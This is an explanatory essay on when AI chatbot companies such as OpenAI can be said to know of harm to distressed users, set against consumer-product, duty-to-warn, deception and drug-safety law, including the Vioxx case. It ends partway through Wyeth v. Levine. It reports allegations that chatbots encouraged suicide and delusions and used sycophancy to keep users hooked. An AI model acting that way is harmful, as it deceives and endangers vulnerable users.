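# What an AI company knows about harm to its users, and when it must act

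## What a company can see of its users' distress, and what counts as knowing

The companies that run widely used chatbots, above all OpenAI with ChatGPT, receive each message on their own computers and keep a large share of them. Some messages come from people who are thinking of suicide, losing touch with reality, or starting to depend on the chatbot in place of other people. A company can count such conversations in its records and can sometimes tell whose they are. Courts, regulators and the companies are still arguing over when this amounts to knowing that a product may be doing harm, and what the company must then do.

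According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), the company may alert a parent whose ChatGPT account is linked to their teenager's if its software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm in the teenager's chats. By then a person has looked at the child's situation and reached a view about it, which is about as close to knowing as a company gets. Most of what companies learn about their users' distress is much less certain.

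### From a chat to a report

Stored conversations are the first place an AI company can see its users' distress. They are part of what engineers call telemetry, the data a company automatically collects about how people use its product. For most products, this means clicks, crashes and minutes of use. For a chatbot, it includes the content of the chats, so the company may hold a user's own account of a bad night and a record of when the user began writing it.

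A lawsuit by the New York Times against OpenAI gives some idea of how many conversations the company stores. The newspaper first asked for 1.4 billion conversations and later for a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) that nearly all of these users had nothing to do with the case. Among other alternatives, it had offered high-level data on how people used ChatGPT within the sample. If OpenAI can sort 20 million old chats by type of use for a court opponent, it can presumably do the same for its own safety staff. But the record is incomplete because users can delete their chats, and a legal hold bars OpenAI from using the material set aside for the case for any other purpose.

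Nobody can read every conversation, so software screens them first. A classifier is a program that labels messages or conversations, for example as showing suicidal intent. OpenAI's classifiers work on text, images and audio in real time. The company's *Transparency & content moderation* lists other tools, including blocklists, hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files) and reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before they answer. Hash-matching is of little use for detecting despair, which has no fixed wording, so detection depends mostly on classifiers and reasoning models. These also have to assess more than one message at a time. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that a remark that seems harmless alone can look different at the end of a long conversation.

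A classifier typically gives each conversation a score, and the company chooses the score above which the program raises a flag. A lower threshold improves recall, the share of real cases that the classifier flags. But it also flags more people who are quoting a song or planning a crime novel, which lowers precision, the share of flagged cases that are real. When real cases are rare, precision can be very low even if the classifier seems accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 users in a million are in real danger in a given week, and that the classifier flags 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 900 people who are in danger and 9,990 who are not, so its precision is about 8 percent.

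The same classifier can still be fine for counting. The company has people read a random sample of chats and label them by hand, and from their labels it works out the classifier's precision and recall. It can then correct the raw count:

prevalence = share of users flagged × precision ÷ recall

With the invented numbers, this is 1.089 percent × 8.26 percent ÷ 90 percent, or 0.1 percent, which is correct. The result is a prevalence estimate, meaning the estimated share of users or messages that show a given sign in a given period. Its weak point is recall. The 100 people the classifier missed are among some 989,000 it did not flag, so a reader would have to go through nearly 10,000 unflagged users, on average, to find one of them. Few companies will have paid for much of that reading, and if a company guesses recall too high, its prevalence estimate will be too low.

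Trained reviewers at OpenAI check flags on particular accounts. They look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems may pick up a worrying sign "without fully capturing intent or nuance". They can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules or refer the case for deeper investigation. The company reserves these investigations for a small number of cases and uses structured criteria to carry them out. OpenAI describes this process mainly for threats of violence, though its alerts to parents also depend on human review.

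Who these reviewers are is in dispute. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have brought a proposed class action alleging that people at outside companies read millions of conversations without the users' consent. OpenAI says publicly that reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and have a duty of confidentiality.

A company also learns about harm when someone reports it. OpenAI accepts reports from users and notices from outsiders, and says it aims to review them as quickly as possible. A complaint often includes details that a log lacks, namely a name, a date, and a claim that the person came to harm after the conversation ended. But OpenAI describes this channel as one for reporting violations of its content rules. A sister who wants to report that her brother has stopped sleeping and now believes he has a mission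 would be using a form that wasn't designed for reporting distress.

A company can also study distress through experiments. In an A/B test, it gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. The usual measures are commercial, such as how long people stay and whether they return the next day, but the company could also compare distress flags. If each group has a million users, and 1,000 people raise a flag under the old version against 1,200 under the new one, the gap of 200 is more than four times what chance would ordinarily produce. In groups of 10,000, the same rates would give 10 and 12, a difference that could easily be chance. A firm with hundreds of millions of users can therefore detect changes that no clinic or university could.

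A company can use surveys to ask people whether they feel lonelier than they did or see less of their friends, which chat logs can't reliably show. But people choose whether to reply, and those in the worst state may well be the least likely to.

Eventually the results appear in something employees read, such as a dashboard, a slide or a research memo. This last step matters a great deal legally because it ties the information to a reader and a date.

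### A statistic, a version, a person

The numbers and flags from this process support quite different actions, depending on what they are about.

The broadest kind of knowledge a company can have of its users' distress is a statistic about all of them. OpenAI published several in October 2025, on signs of suicidal planning, psychosis and emotional reliance. Such a figure shows the size of the problem. OpenAI put its weekly users at 800 million in November 2025, and at that scale even a rate of one in ten thousand would mean 80,000 people a week. That is reason enough to fund research, to build crisis help into the product for everybody and, arguably, to publish the number. But the figure is poor evidence that the product caused the distress, because any group of 800 million people would include many in crisis, even without chatbots. It also does not identify anyone to help, because a team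 can produce an excellent estimate from anonymous samples without being able to name anyone in them.

A signal about one product version is narrower but gives much stronger evidence of cause. If distress flags rise in the group that got the new model and stay flat in the group that did not, then either chance or the new model explains the difference, and with large groups chance can soon be ruled out. Such a result could justify holding back a release, returning to the old version or warning the people who have used the new one. But the flags measure only users' language. If people find the new version easier to confide in, they may disclose distress they used to keep to themselves, and flags would rise though nobody's condition got worse. So somebody has to read a sample of the chats before drawing conclusions about harm. Even a solid result would not show whether the new version injured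 any particular user, since most users flagged under it would have been flagged under the old version too.

A flag on one person calls for a quicker response. ChatGPT shows users in distress the details of local crisis services, and OpenAI can move a conversation that shows signs of acute distress to a model it considers better suited. Parents whose accounts are linked to a teenager's may get an alert. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact whom the company could notify. If there is an imminent and credible danger to other people, the company goes to the police, which raises separate problems. All of these responses can go wrong. If the classifier's precision is 8 percent, a company that alerted families on its flags alone would frighten eleven households for every one that needed the call, and would disclose something private each time. Human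 review reduces these errors, but the company can then no longer say that only a machine has seen the message.

A single flag about a desperate user does not prove that the product is defective. Two hundred transcripts in which the chatbot encourages the same delusion might, but someone has to compare them, and the reviewers who decide individual cases may have neither the time nor the instructions to do so.

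### Actual, constructive and attributed knowledge

Actual knowledge is what a company's people were in fact aware of. Plaintiffs look for evidence of it in emails, memos and review notes, which they obtain through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant internal documents. Before then, they can only allege it. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a teenager who died after long use of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. The plaintiff also sued Google, and the judge allowed the claim that Google had actual knowledge of the product's harms to proceed, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which acted for the plaintiff. The defendants denied owing the boy any duty. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Google knew of any harms. The case settled before a court reached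 the merits, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026).

Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a company as knowing because a reasonable company would have found it out. The rule is meant to keep companies from benefiting by not looking, and it applies after a sale as well as before. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, New Jersey's highest court held that a manufacturer that later learns of a danger, or should have learned of it, may have to take reasonable steps to notify buyers. Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* includes a passage from the decision.

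This is the rule that chatbot companies have most reason to worry about, because so much of the evidence is already on their own servers. Plaintiffs can argue that a company that runs classifiers for other purposes could have used one to look for this problem sooner. The companies' best reply is that users are entitled to privacy, and that nobody expects a telephone company to listen to calls in case a subscriber sounds unwell. OpenAI is developing encryption that would strengthen this reply. Chats would be unreadable even to OpenAI, except that automated systems would detect safety problems and a small team would review only the most serious cases. A company with such a system could truthfully say that it had not seen a given conversation. It is unclear whether a court would accept the design as reasonable or treat it as a way of not finding out. OpenAI has already argued, in answer to a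 suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, that it could not have known what the gunman planned, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A corporation has no mind, so the law needs a rule of attribution to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2019), in its rules on hazard reports (part 1115 of title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations), treats a firm as having information once it reaches an official or employee who can reasonably be expected to grasp its significance. This applies even if the chief executive has not heard it. At a chatbot company, that description would fit a safety researcher viewing a dashboard, and probably a trained reviewer reading a flagged chat. It would hardly fit a billing clerk.

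The rule fits two cases badly. Reviewers who work for a contractor are not, on the face of it, officials or employees of the firm, though the ordinary law of agency might bring them within the rule. A classifier is not an employee either, so if it raises a flag that nobody opens, no person has received anything. A second Commission rule would probably cover unopened flags, since it also treats a firm as knowing whatever it would have known had it used due care to find out whether complaints and other reports were true. A firm that runs a classifier but assigns no one to read its flags would have trouble meeting that standard.

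### The reporting clock for consumer products

The same federal rules set deadlines for a duty that depends on what a company knows. Makers, importers, distributors and retailers of consumer products must inform the Commission when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The rules set three deadlines, and weekends and holidays do not count towards any of them.

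| What has to happen | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The information travels from the employee who understands it to the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting | 5 days at most, in ordinary circumstances |
| The firm investigates whether it has something to report | 10 days, unless it can show that a longer period is reasonable |
| The firm reports, once its information reasonably supports the conclusion | 24 hours |

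Added together, these come to sixteen working days, a little over three weeks. The Commission does not add them up this way, and a firm cannot treat the total as an allowance, because if the facts become clear on the third day of an investigation, the 24 hours start then. After the ten days, the Commission assumes that the firm knows whatever a diligent inquiry would have found. The Commission's standing advice is "When in doubt, report," according to Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026). The edition of the rules cited here is from 2019, but the same article says the 24-hour and ten-day limits still apply.

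A firm should not wait for complete or accurate estimates of risk, or for somebody to get hurt, before reporting. The information it has to weigh includes complaints, lawsuits, test reports, epidemiological studies and data on design changes that affect safety. That last category would seem to cover a chatbot company's A/B test of a new model. If there is information that a defect may have contributed to a death, the firm must report it unless it has investigated and concluded that it need not. The Commission makes reporting fairly easy. The firm need not admit to a defect and may deny one, and the Commission does not routinely release reports until its staff have made a preliminary finding of hazard. A company can therefore meet this duty in full while its customers hear nothing for some time.

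The Commission also explains how it tells a defect from a risk that people simply accept. A knife can maim, but its sharpness is not a defect because a knife must be sharp to work. The Commission does find a design defect in a kite made of electrically conductive material, which makes the kite prettier but can electrocute a child who flies it into a power line. Whether a chatbot's warmth is more like the knife's sharpness or the kite's material is debatable. A company will say that people come for a sympathetic listener and that any listener worth having carries some risk. Its critics will say that the product could answer questions without professing to care. The Commission weighs a product's usefulness and necessity against the nature of the risk, who is exposed to it and how obvious it is. The result could well differ between a tool for writing code and a companion app for lonely teenagers.

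None of this makes OpenAI subject to part 1115. The Consumer Product Safety Act has its own definition of a consumer product, and the Commission's worked examples are appliances, running shoes, kites, power tools and garage fans. The rules are useful here as a model of a duty to act on incomplete information.

### The duty to warn after a sale

A duty to warn is a legal duty to tell users, or people in danger, about a risk. The usual American statement of how it works after a product has left the shop is section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998. A restatement is a summary of the law by a body of judges, professors and practitioners, and it binds nobody until a court adopts it. Under section 10 a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn if a reasonable seller in its position would have warned, and a reasonable seller would do so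 when four things are true together:

1. The product carries a substantial risk of injury or damage, and the seller is aware of this or reasonably ought to be.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. The seller can get a warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

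The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001) shows how the factors apply. In 1966 Ariens made a snow blower that John Lewis bought second-hand in 1982. Studies published in 1971 and 1975 had described accidents with snow blowers and recommended warnings. In 1988 Lewis slipped while clearing his drive and lost four fingers in the machine. The court adopted section 10 but found against him. It held that he belonged to a group of later owners too large and scattered for a manufacturer to find, and that a warning in the early 1970s would not have helped him because he did not yet own the machine.

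States differ in how far they follow this approach. According to the same judgment, Iowa had adopted section 10, while Kansas, New York and North Dakota used similar lists of factors. New York's list includes the number of reported incidents and the seller's ability to track the product after sale. A federal appeals court had concluded that Nebraska would impose no such duty.

The obstacle that defeated Lewis hardly exists for a chatbot. A company with registered users knows which accounts are active and can show them a notice at their next login, at almost no cost. Other parts of the test are harder to meet. Someone who has come to believe over several weeks that the chatbot is a conscious being may be unable to act on a line of text that denies it. A company may also argue that everybody has already read about the risks in the newspapers, but users would not learn from general stories about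 chatbots that last month's update made things worse.

The rule is also an odd fit here because it developed around machines that manufacturers no longer controlled after sale. The Massachusetts court limited the duty to substantial dangers and said it does not extend to telling owners about safer designs. Unlike those machines, a chatbot stays under the company's control. OpenAI can replace the model behind every conversation without a recall, so a warning alone seems a modest requirement.

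### Deception

A company can also face legal action for what it says. US state consumer-protection laws forbid deceptive trade practices, and a public assurance of safety may be deceptive if the company's internal data contradict it. Because the wrong is the contradiction itself, a prevalence estimate or a bad test result can matter a great deal even though it would prove little about any one user's injury.

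On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia brought suits of this kind against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, about products that were harmful. As examples of harm, they cite encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions. They point to whistleblowers and other insiders as a sign that OpenAI should have known of the dangers. They also treat the sycophancy of some models, meaning a tendency to flatter and agree with users whatever the merits, as a means of keeping people hooked. Florida had already sued in June over similar concerns. No court has ruled on these allegations. Before the October suits, OpenAI said publicly that it trains ChatGPT to calm a crisis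 and direct people to outside help, and that it keeps strengthening its safeguards.

The success of a deception claim will depend on the company's exact words. In its October 2025 overview, OpenAI wrote that it designs and trains its models "to prioritize safety from the start", which would be hard to disprove with statistics. If a company instead claims that a new model gives harmful answers in fewer than a stated number of cases per thousand, its own test results will show whether that is true. Unfortunately, this gives lawyers a reason to advise companies to make vague statements rather than publish numbers.

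### Three duties

These rules can require a company to investigate, to disclose, or to change the product, and one of these duties may apply well before the others.

Investigating means finding out whether a worrying sign is real and whether the product has anything to do with it, and it requires the least evidence to trigger. A cluster of similar complaints should be enough, as should a prevalence estimate that has doubled since the spring. Under the consumer-product rules, a firm gains nothing by not investigating, because the Commission will treat it as having known what it would have found.

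A company's duty to disclose depends on whom it would be telling. The Commission wants a report as soon as the information reasonably supports a conclusion, long before anyone has proved a defect. Section 10 covers telling users and requires a substantial risk. A parent or trusted contact needs to hear about one person, not a national figure. Deception law does not generally require a company to publish what it measures, but it makes contradicting those measurements legally risky.

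A company can change the product by withdrawing a version, retraining the model or adding a safeguard. With physical goods this usually comes last, because it costs the most. A firm may agree on a corrective plan with the Commission, which can include repair, replacement or refund as well as steps to stop the problem from recurring. The Commission can also order such remedies when a product presents a substantial hazard. With chatbots the order is partly reversed, because going back to last month's model may be quicker than finding out exactly what is wrong with this month's. That is a fair argument for acting on weaker evidence, but it has a limit. A company could reduce its distress flags in an afternoon by having the chatbot refuse to talk about suicide, and people who had been getting some help from those conversations would lose it.

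### Whether a chatbot is a product

Courts are still deciding whether a chatbot counts as a product. The answer matters because strict product liability, which makes even a careful seller liable for a defect, applies to products, and section 10 likewise covers those who sell or distribute them.

Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), and it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models. In May 2025 the federal judge in *Garcia* sided with the plaintiff on this point, holding that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Claims about missing age checks and characters with human mannerisms counted as product claims. Arnold & Porter think the question remained open in the case, which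 is a narrower reading than the judge's wording suggests. But she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and no other court has to follow her.

OpenAI argues in the Florida State University suits that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, let alone a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings in the ChatGPT cases that California has coordinated before one court in San Francisco. If a court accepts this description, it seems unlikely to be as decisive as the National Law Review expects. In coordinated suits by young users, a California court held that social media platforms were not products and dismissed the product claims, but it let the negligence claims proceed. A plaintiff claiming negligence must still show that the company owed a duty of care. What the company knew, or should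 have found in its own logs, is a large part of showing that the harm was foreseeable. The attorneys general's deception claims would survive a ruling that ChatGPT is a service, because they concern what OpenAI told the public.

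## Drug safety: how a reported harm becomes a duty to act

Governments have set out what a company must do when it hears of harm more fully for medicines than for any other product. Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm after they are on the market. It is necessary because the trials before approval are too small and too short to reveal every harm. A trial of 3,000 patients will probably include nobody with a reaction that affects one person in 10,000, and a one-year trial can't show harms that first appear in the third year.

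The main American rule is section 314.80 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR). Its European counterpart is the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001). Companies and regulators in Europe also use the good pharmacovigilance practices, guidelines that apply to every medicine authorised in the EU, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Introductory cover note* (2025).

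### A report arrives

An adverse event is a harm that follows use of a product. The American rule for drugs covers these events "whether or not considered drug related", including overdose, abuse, withdrawal symptoms and a drug's failure to work. The company must promptly review any information it receives about them from any source, at home or abroad, including its own studies, medical journals and unpublished papers.

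A case needs very little information to qualify. The international standard, *Post-Approval Safety Data* (2025), comes from ICH, a council that harmonises drug rules across countries. It sets four minimum criteria: an event, a suspect medicine, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. "Identifiable" only means there is evidence of a real person, so an age or a sex is enough for the patient, and the reporter may stay anonymous. A username alone is not enough, nor is a remark that "a few patients" felt ill. If one of the four is missing, the company should try to obtain it.

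The reporting period starts on what ICH calls day zero, the day any of the company's personnel first has those four facts. Contractors acting for the company count as personnel. This is stricter than the American rules for consumer products, which allow time for the information to reach senior staff. ICH is stricter still about websites and apps that a drug company runs itself. The company should screen them regularly, and day zero is the day somebody posted the information, even if no employee had read it yet. This provision clearly bears on chatbots, though the comparison with drugs is imperfect.

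### Serious and unexpected

The company next sorts the case by two tests. An event is serious if it results in death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if it puts the patient at immediate risk of death. Other important medical events can also count as serious, based on medical judgement, and the American rule gives drug dependency as an example.

An event is unexpected if the drug's current label doesn't list it, even if a pharmacologist would have predicted it. An event is also unexpected if it is much more severe than the label describes, such as the death of liver tissue when the label mentions only raised liver enzymes. ICH advises companies to treat an event as unexpected when they are in doubt, and to treat a death as unexpected unless the label states that the reaction can be fatal.

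In the United States, drug companies must report an adverse event to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 calendar days if it is both serious and not listed on the drug's label. In Europe, they must report every serious suspected reaction within 15 days, even if the label already lists it.

| Information | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and unexpected | 15 calendar days from first receipt | 15 days from gaining knowledge |
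| Serious, already on the label | In the next periodic report | 15 days from gaining knowledge |
| Not serious | In the next periodic report | 90 days, for events within the EU |
| Periodic report | Every quarter for three years, then yearly | At intervals set in the drug's authorisation |

A weakness of the American scheme is that once a harm is on the label, companies include further cases only in periodic reports, even if there are suddenly many more of them. Companies once had to send expedited reports when a known event became more frequent, but the FDA revoked that requirement in June 1997.

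### Why nobody waits for proof

None of these deadlines depends on showing that the drug caused the event. If a doctor or patient reports a case unprompted, ICH treats the report as a suspicion that the drug was the cause, even if the reporter doesn't say so. The company must therefore report the case even if it thinks something else was the cause.

Reporting doesn't require proof that the drug caused the harm, because a single case can rarely settle that. If twelve doctors in twelve cities each see one patient on the same drug with the same rare liver failure, only someone who receives all twelve reports can see the pattern. If proof were required first, the reports would never be brought together. Under the American rules for both drugs and consumer products, filing a report is not an admission that the product is at fault.

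After reporting a case on the 15-day timetable, the company must promptly investigate it and send any new information within 15 days of learning it. If its inquiries fail, it should keep a record of the attempts. The report form has fields for whether the symptom faded when the patient stopped the drug and whether it came back when the patient started again. This is about as close to an experiment as a single case allows. Companies must keep records of all known adverse events, including raw data, for ten years. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if its maker fails to keep these records or make these reports.

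Studies are the one large exception. A company need not send a 15-day report on an event from a study after approval unless it concludes that there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it. This is a sensible way to limit reports of unrelated illnesses, since people in a long trial will have all kinds of illnesses and a comparison group can help show which ones the drug caused. But it means the company's own opinion about cause matters most where the evidence is best. ICH partly addresses this problem by asking companies to tell regulators as soon as possible about study findings that could change the balance of a drug's risks and benefits, such as increased mortality.

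### Counting reports against each other

Regulators and companies pool the reports in databases too large for anyone to read through. They then look for disproportionality, meaning that a particular event makes up an unusually large share of the reports on a particular drug. Suppose that 500 reports concern one drug and 20 of them mention a certain event, while the database holds 50,000 reports on other drugs and 200 of those mention it. The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, is

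(20 ÷ 500) ÷ (200 ÷ 50,000) = 0.04 ÷ 0.004 = 10

If the drug had no connection with the event, one would expect about two such reports among the 500. There are 20.

The usual screening thresholds, from a 2001 paper by Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis, are a PRR of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would give, and a value of 4 or more occurs by chance a little less than one time in twenty. In the example it is about 148. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) describes another common approach, which combines a minimum number of cases with the lower end of the ratio's confidence interval. In the example, the 95 percent interval runs from about 6.4 to 15.7, so the lower end is far above 1, which would mean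 no excess.

The minimum number of cases matters because a single report among 25 would also give a PRR of 10, with the lower end of its interval still at about 1.5. A database with thousands of drugs and thousands of possible events will contain many such results by chance. The agency therefore prefers to limit false alarms by requiring more cases, because raising the threshold for the ratio could hide real reactions that increase a risk only modestly.

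Both denominators in the PRR count reports, not patients, so a PRR of 10 does not mean that people on the drug are ten times as likely to suffer the event. The reports don't show how many people took the drug, so the 20 cases might come from 10,000 patients or 10 million. The ratio can also change when the harm stays the same. If doctors had sent in only 250 reports on the drug, including the same 20 cases, the PRR would be 20. If reports of the same event with another medicine had raised the comparison figure to 2,000 in 50,000, the PRR would be 1 and the screen would not flag the drug.

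The ratio also does not establish cause. A drug for heart failure will attract reports of heart attacks because its users already have heart disease. A television programme about a side effect may prompt a hundred reports of it, and two people may report the same patient. The ratio does carry some information, since the European Medicines Agency cites research in which it correlated with the relative risks found in epidemiological studies, but its purpose is to help reviewers choose which case files to read.

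The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* describes a list of medical events so serious that the agency's reviewers give them special attention regardless of the statistics.

### From a signal to a changed label

A safety signal is information that suggests a new link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to need checking. It can also concern a known reaction that has become more frequent or more severe. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out how to check a signal.

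Reviewers first validate the signal by reading the cases to see whether they support a link. They look for symptoms that began at a similar interval after the first dose or got worse with higher doses, for a plausible biological mechanism, and for patients whose symptoms have no other obvious explanation. A regulator assigned to the drug then has 30 days to decide whether a validated signal in the EU's tracking system should go before the agency's expert committee on drug risk. Confirming the signal in this way does not mean that the drug is the cause. The committee decides how urgent the signal is, and if it warrants a full assessment, reviewers also examine trials, published research and data on who takes the drug.

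The possible outcomes range from a new line in the product information to withdrawal from the market. The agency tells companies and regulators to consider protective measures at any stage, and recognises that patients may need them before the assessment is over. A company should notify the authorities within three working days of establishing that a problem could have a major effect on a drug's balance of risks and benefits and may need prompt action.

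Companies must also be able to retrieve records of when and how they reached decisions on safety concerns. In a later lawsuit, those records would show much of what the company knew and when.

American labelling law sets a similarly low bar for a warning. While Merck sold Vioxx, a manufacturer had to add a warning as soon as there was reasonable evidence of an association between a drug and a serious hazard. The regulations explicitly did not require proof of a causal relationship. The main question in the Vioxx affair was how much evidence counted as reasonable.

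### Vioxx: what Merck knew in 2000

Merck began selling Vioxx, its brand of the painkiller rofecoxib, in 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, one of which helps protect the stomach lining. Vioxx mainly blocked the other, and Merck hoped it would treat arthritis with fewer ulcers and bleeds.

The company tested this in the VIGOR trial, with 8,076 rheumatoid arthritis patients. About half took 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use, and the rest took naproxen. Claire Bombardier and colleagues published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000. Over a median follow-up of nine months, patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems, but 0.4 percent of them had a heart attack, compared with 0.1 percent on naproxen.

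Those percentages represented 17 and 4 heart attacks, but the complete count was 20 and 4. In December 2005 the journal's editors published an expression of concern because at least two of the authors had known about the three missing cases months before the paper was published. The authors replied that the three heart attacks had happened after the trial's planned cut-off date for heart events. The editors were unhappy that this date was earlier than the cut-off for stomach events.

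Merck had the main results in March 2000. That month Edward Scolnick, the head of its research laboratories, wrote in an email that the heart events were clearly there and that he thought the drug's mechanism caused them. Merck later said that this was his first reaction and that he revised it after seeing other data. Publicly, the company said that naproxen, which like aspirin makes blood less likely to clot, had protected the comparison group. On this view, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks because they lacked that protection, not because Vioxx caused them.

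That was possible, but with 20 heart attacks against 4 in groups of nearly equal size, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five. Aspirin, by comparison, had cut first heart attacks by 44 percent in a well-known trial of American doctors. But four cases are very few, and the published confidence interval allowed for a protective effect as small as 30 percent. Merck could also point to trials against placebo, including some in people with Alzheimer's disease, where it saw no similar excess. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't show which explanation was right.

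Merck had to tell the FDA, and it reported the results that March and submitted the trial data in June. Under the exception for studies, it had to send 15-day reports on individual heart attacks only if it concluded that Vioxx might reasonably have caused them, and its stated conclusion was that naproxen explained the difference. Spontaneous reports were unlikely to correct that conclusion, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, and a doctor whose 70-year-old patient had one would seldom suspect a painkiller.

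### The label, the second trial and the withdrawal

The hardest question in the case is whether VIGOR was reasonable evidence of an association, and so required a warning. A drug maker can add a warning first and seek FDA approval afterwards, but Merck instead negotiated the wording with the agency. Meanwhile, in May 2001, Merck issued a press release reaffirming the drug's favourable cardiovascular safety. In September the FDA sent Merck a warning letter objecting that its promotion played down the heart attacks in VIGOR and did not make clear that the naproxen explanation was a hypothesis.

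The new label came in April 2002, some 25 months after Merck first saw the results. It described the heart findings and advised caution in patients with heart disease. But this information appeared under "Precautions", a less prominent heading than "Warnings", and alongside the favorable stomach findings. The label also stated that the significance of the heart findings was unknown. That was a fair description of a disagreement among experts, but a busy doctor could easily have taken it as reassurance.

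No law then required Merck to run a trial designed to measure Vioxx's risk to the heart, and it didn't run one. Instead, it planned to combine the heart results from long placebo trials it was running for other reasons. One of these, APPROVe, tested whether 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day would stop colon growths from coming back. Robert Bresalier and colleagues reported in 2005 that 46 of the 1,287 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar clotting event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. The yearly rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients. Naproxen could not explain the difference, because the comparison group was given a placebo.

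The trial's outside safety monitors recommended stopping it in September 2004, and about a week later, on September 30, Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide without an order from the FDA. Merck defends itself largely by pointing out that it had given the FDA its data and kept placebo trials running, and that when one of them showed a clear excess of harm, it withdrew a drug that had earned $2.5 billion the year before. This defence is stronger than critics sometimes allow. In February 2005, an FDA advisory panel that had seen this evidence voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could go back on sale.

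The best evidence that Merck acted too late was in data that already existed. In a 2004 Lancet paper, Peter Jüni and colleagues combined the Vioxx trials and calculated that, in the data up to the end of 2000, patients on the drug had 2.3 times the heart attack risk of the comparison groups. The excess did not depend on whether the comparison was naproxen, another painkiller or placebo. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier. Merck disputed their choice of trials. Even if only part of their analysis is accepted, it suggests that a plain warning was due well before April 2002, since a warning requires less certainty than a withdrawal.

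In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American injury claims over Vioxx, about 27,000 lawsuits. It admitted no fault, and it had won most of the cases that reached a verdict. Claimants had to show that they had suffered a heart attack or stroke, had received at least 30 pills, and had taken the drug shortly before the event. These conditions stood in for proof that Vioxx had caused a particular person's heart attack, which no trial could have supplied. In a separate case that ended in 2012, Merck pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use.

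### What the FDA can order since 2007

The slow negotiation over the label became a political issue. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told a Senate committee in 2005 that the agency could not simply dictate the wording. The most it could threaten was to try to withdraw the drug's approval, which was out of proportion to a dispute over wording.

Congress changed this in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The FDA can now require a company to carry out a study or clinical trial after approval to assess a known serious risk, investigate a signal of one, or look for one when the available data suggest it may exist. The agency must first find that adverse-event reports and routine surveillance would not be enough. The situation after VIGOR fits this condition well, because more case reports would not have shown whether Vioxx was harmful or naproxen was protective.

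The Act also sets a timetable for changing drug labels. When the FDA notifies a company of new safety information that belongs on a label, the company has 30 days to propose a change or explain why none is needed. Discussions may last another 30 days unless the FDA extends them. The agency then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 days to comply. These steps add up to about three months, and companies that refuse can be fined. The FDA can also require a risk management programme, such as one that restricts who may prescribe a drug.

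These powers shorten the argument only after the regulator has reached a decision. The FDA had the VIGOR data in June 2000 but did not present them to its advisers until February 2001.

### Who is responsible for the label

Because the FDA approves every drug label, a company might reasonably think that an approved label is lawful. Wyeth argued this in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a U.S. Supreme Court case about its nausea drug, Phenergan. In April 2000, Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic with a migraine, and a physician assistant injected Phenergan directly into her vein by IV push. Some of the drug entered an artery, where it causes gangrene, and doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm.

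The label contained a long warning about gangrene and amputation if the drug entered an artery, but no specific warning about IV push. Evidence at the trial showed that giving the drug through a drip almost entirely removes the danger, because the saline will not flow properly if the tube is in the wrong place. The jury also heard evidence of at least 20 similar amputations since the 1960s. It found Wyeth negligent and awarded $7.4 million.

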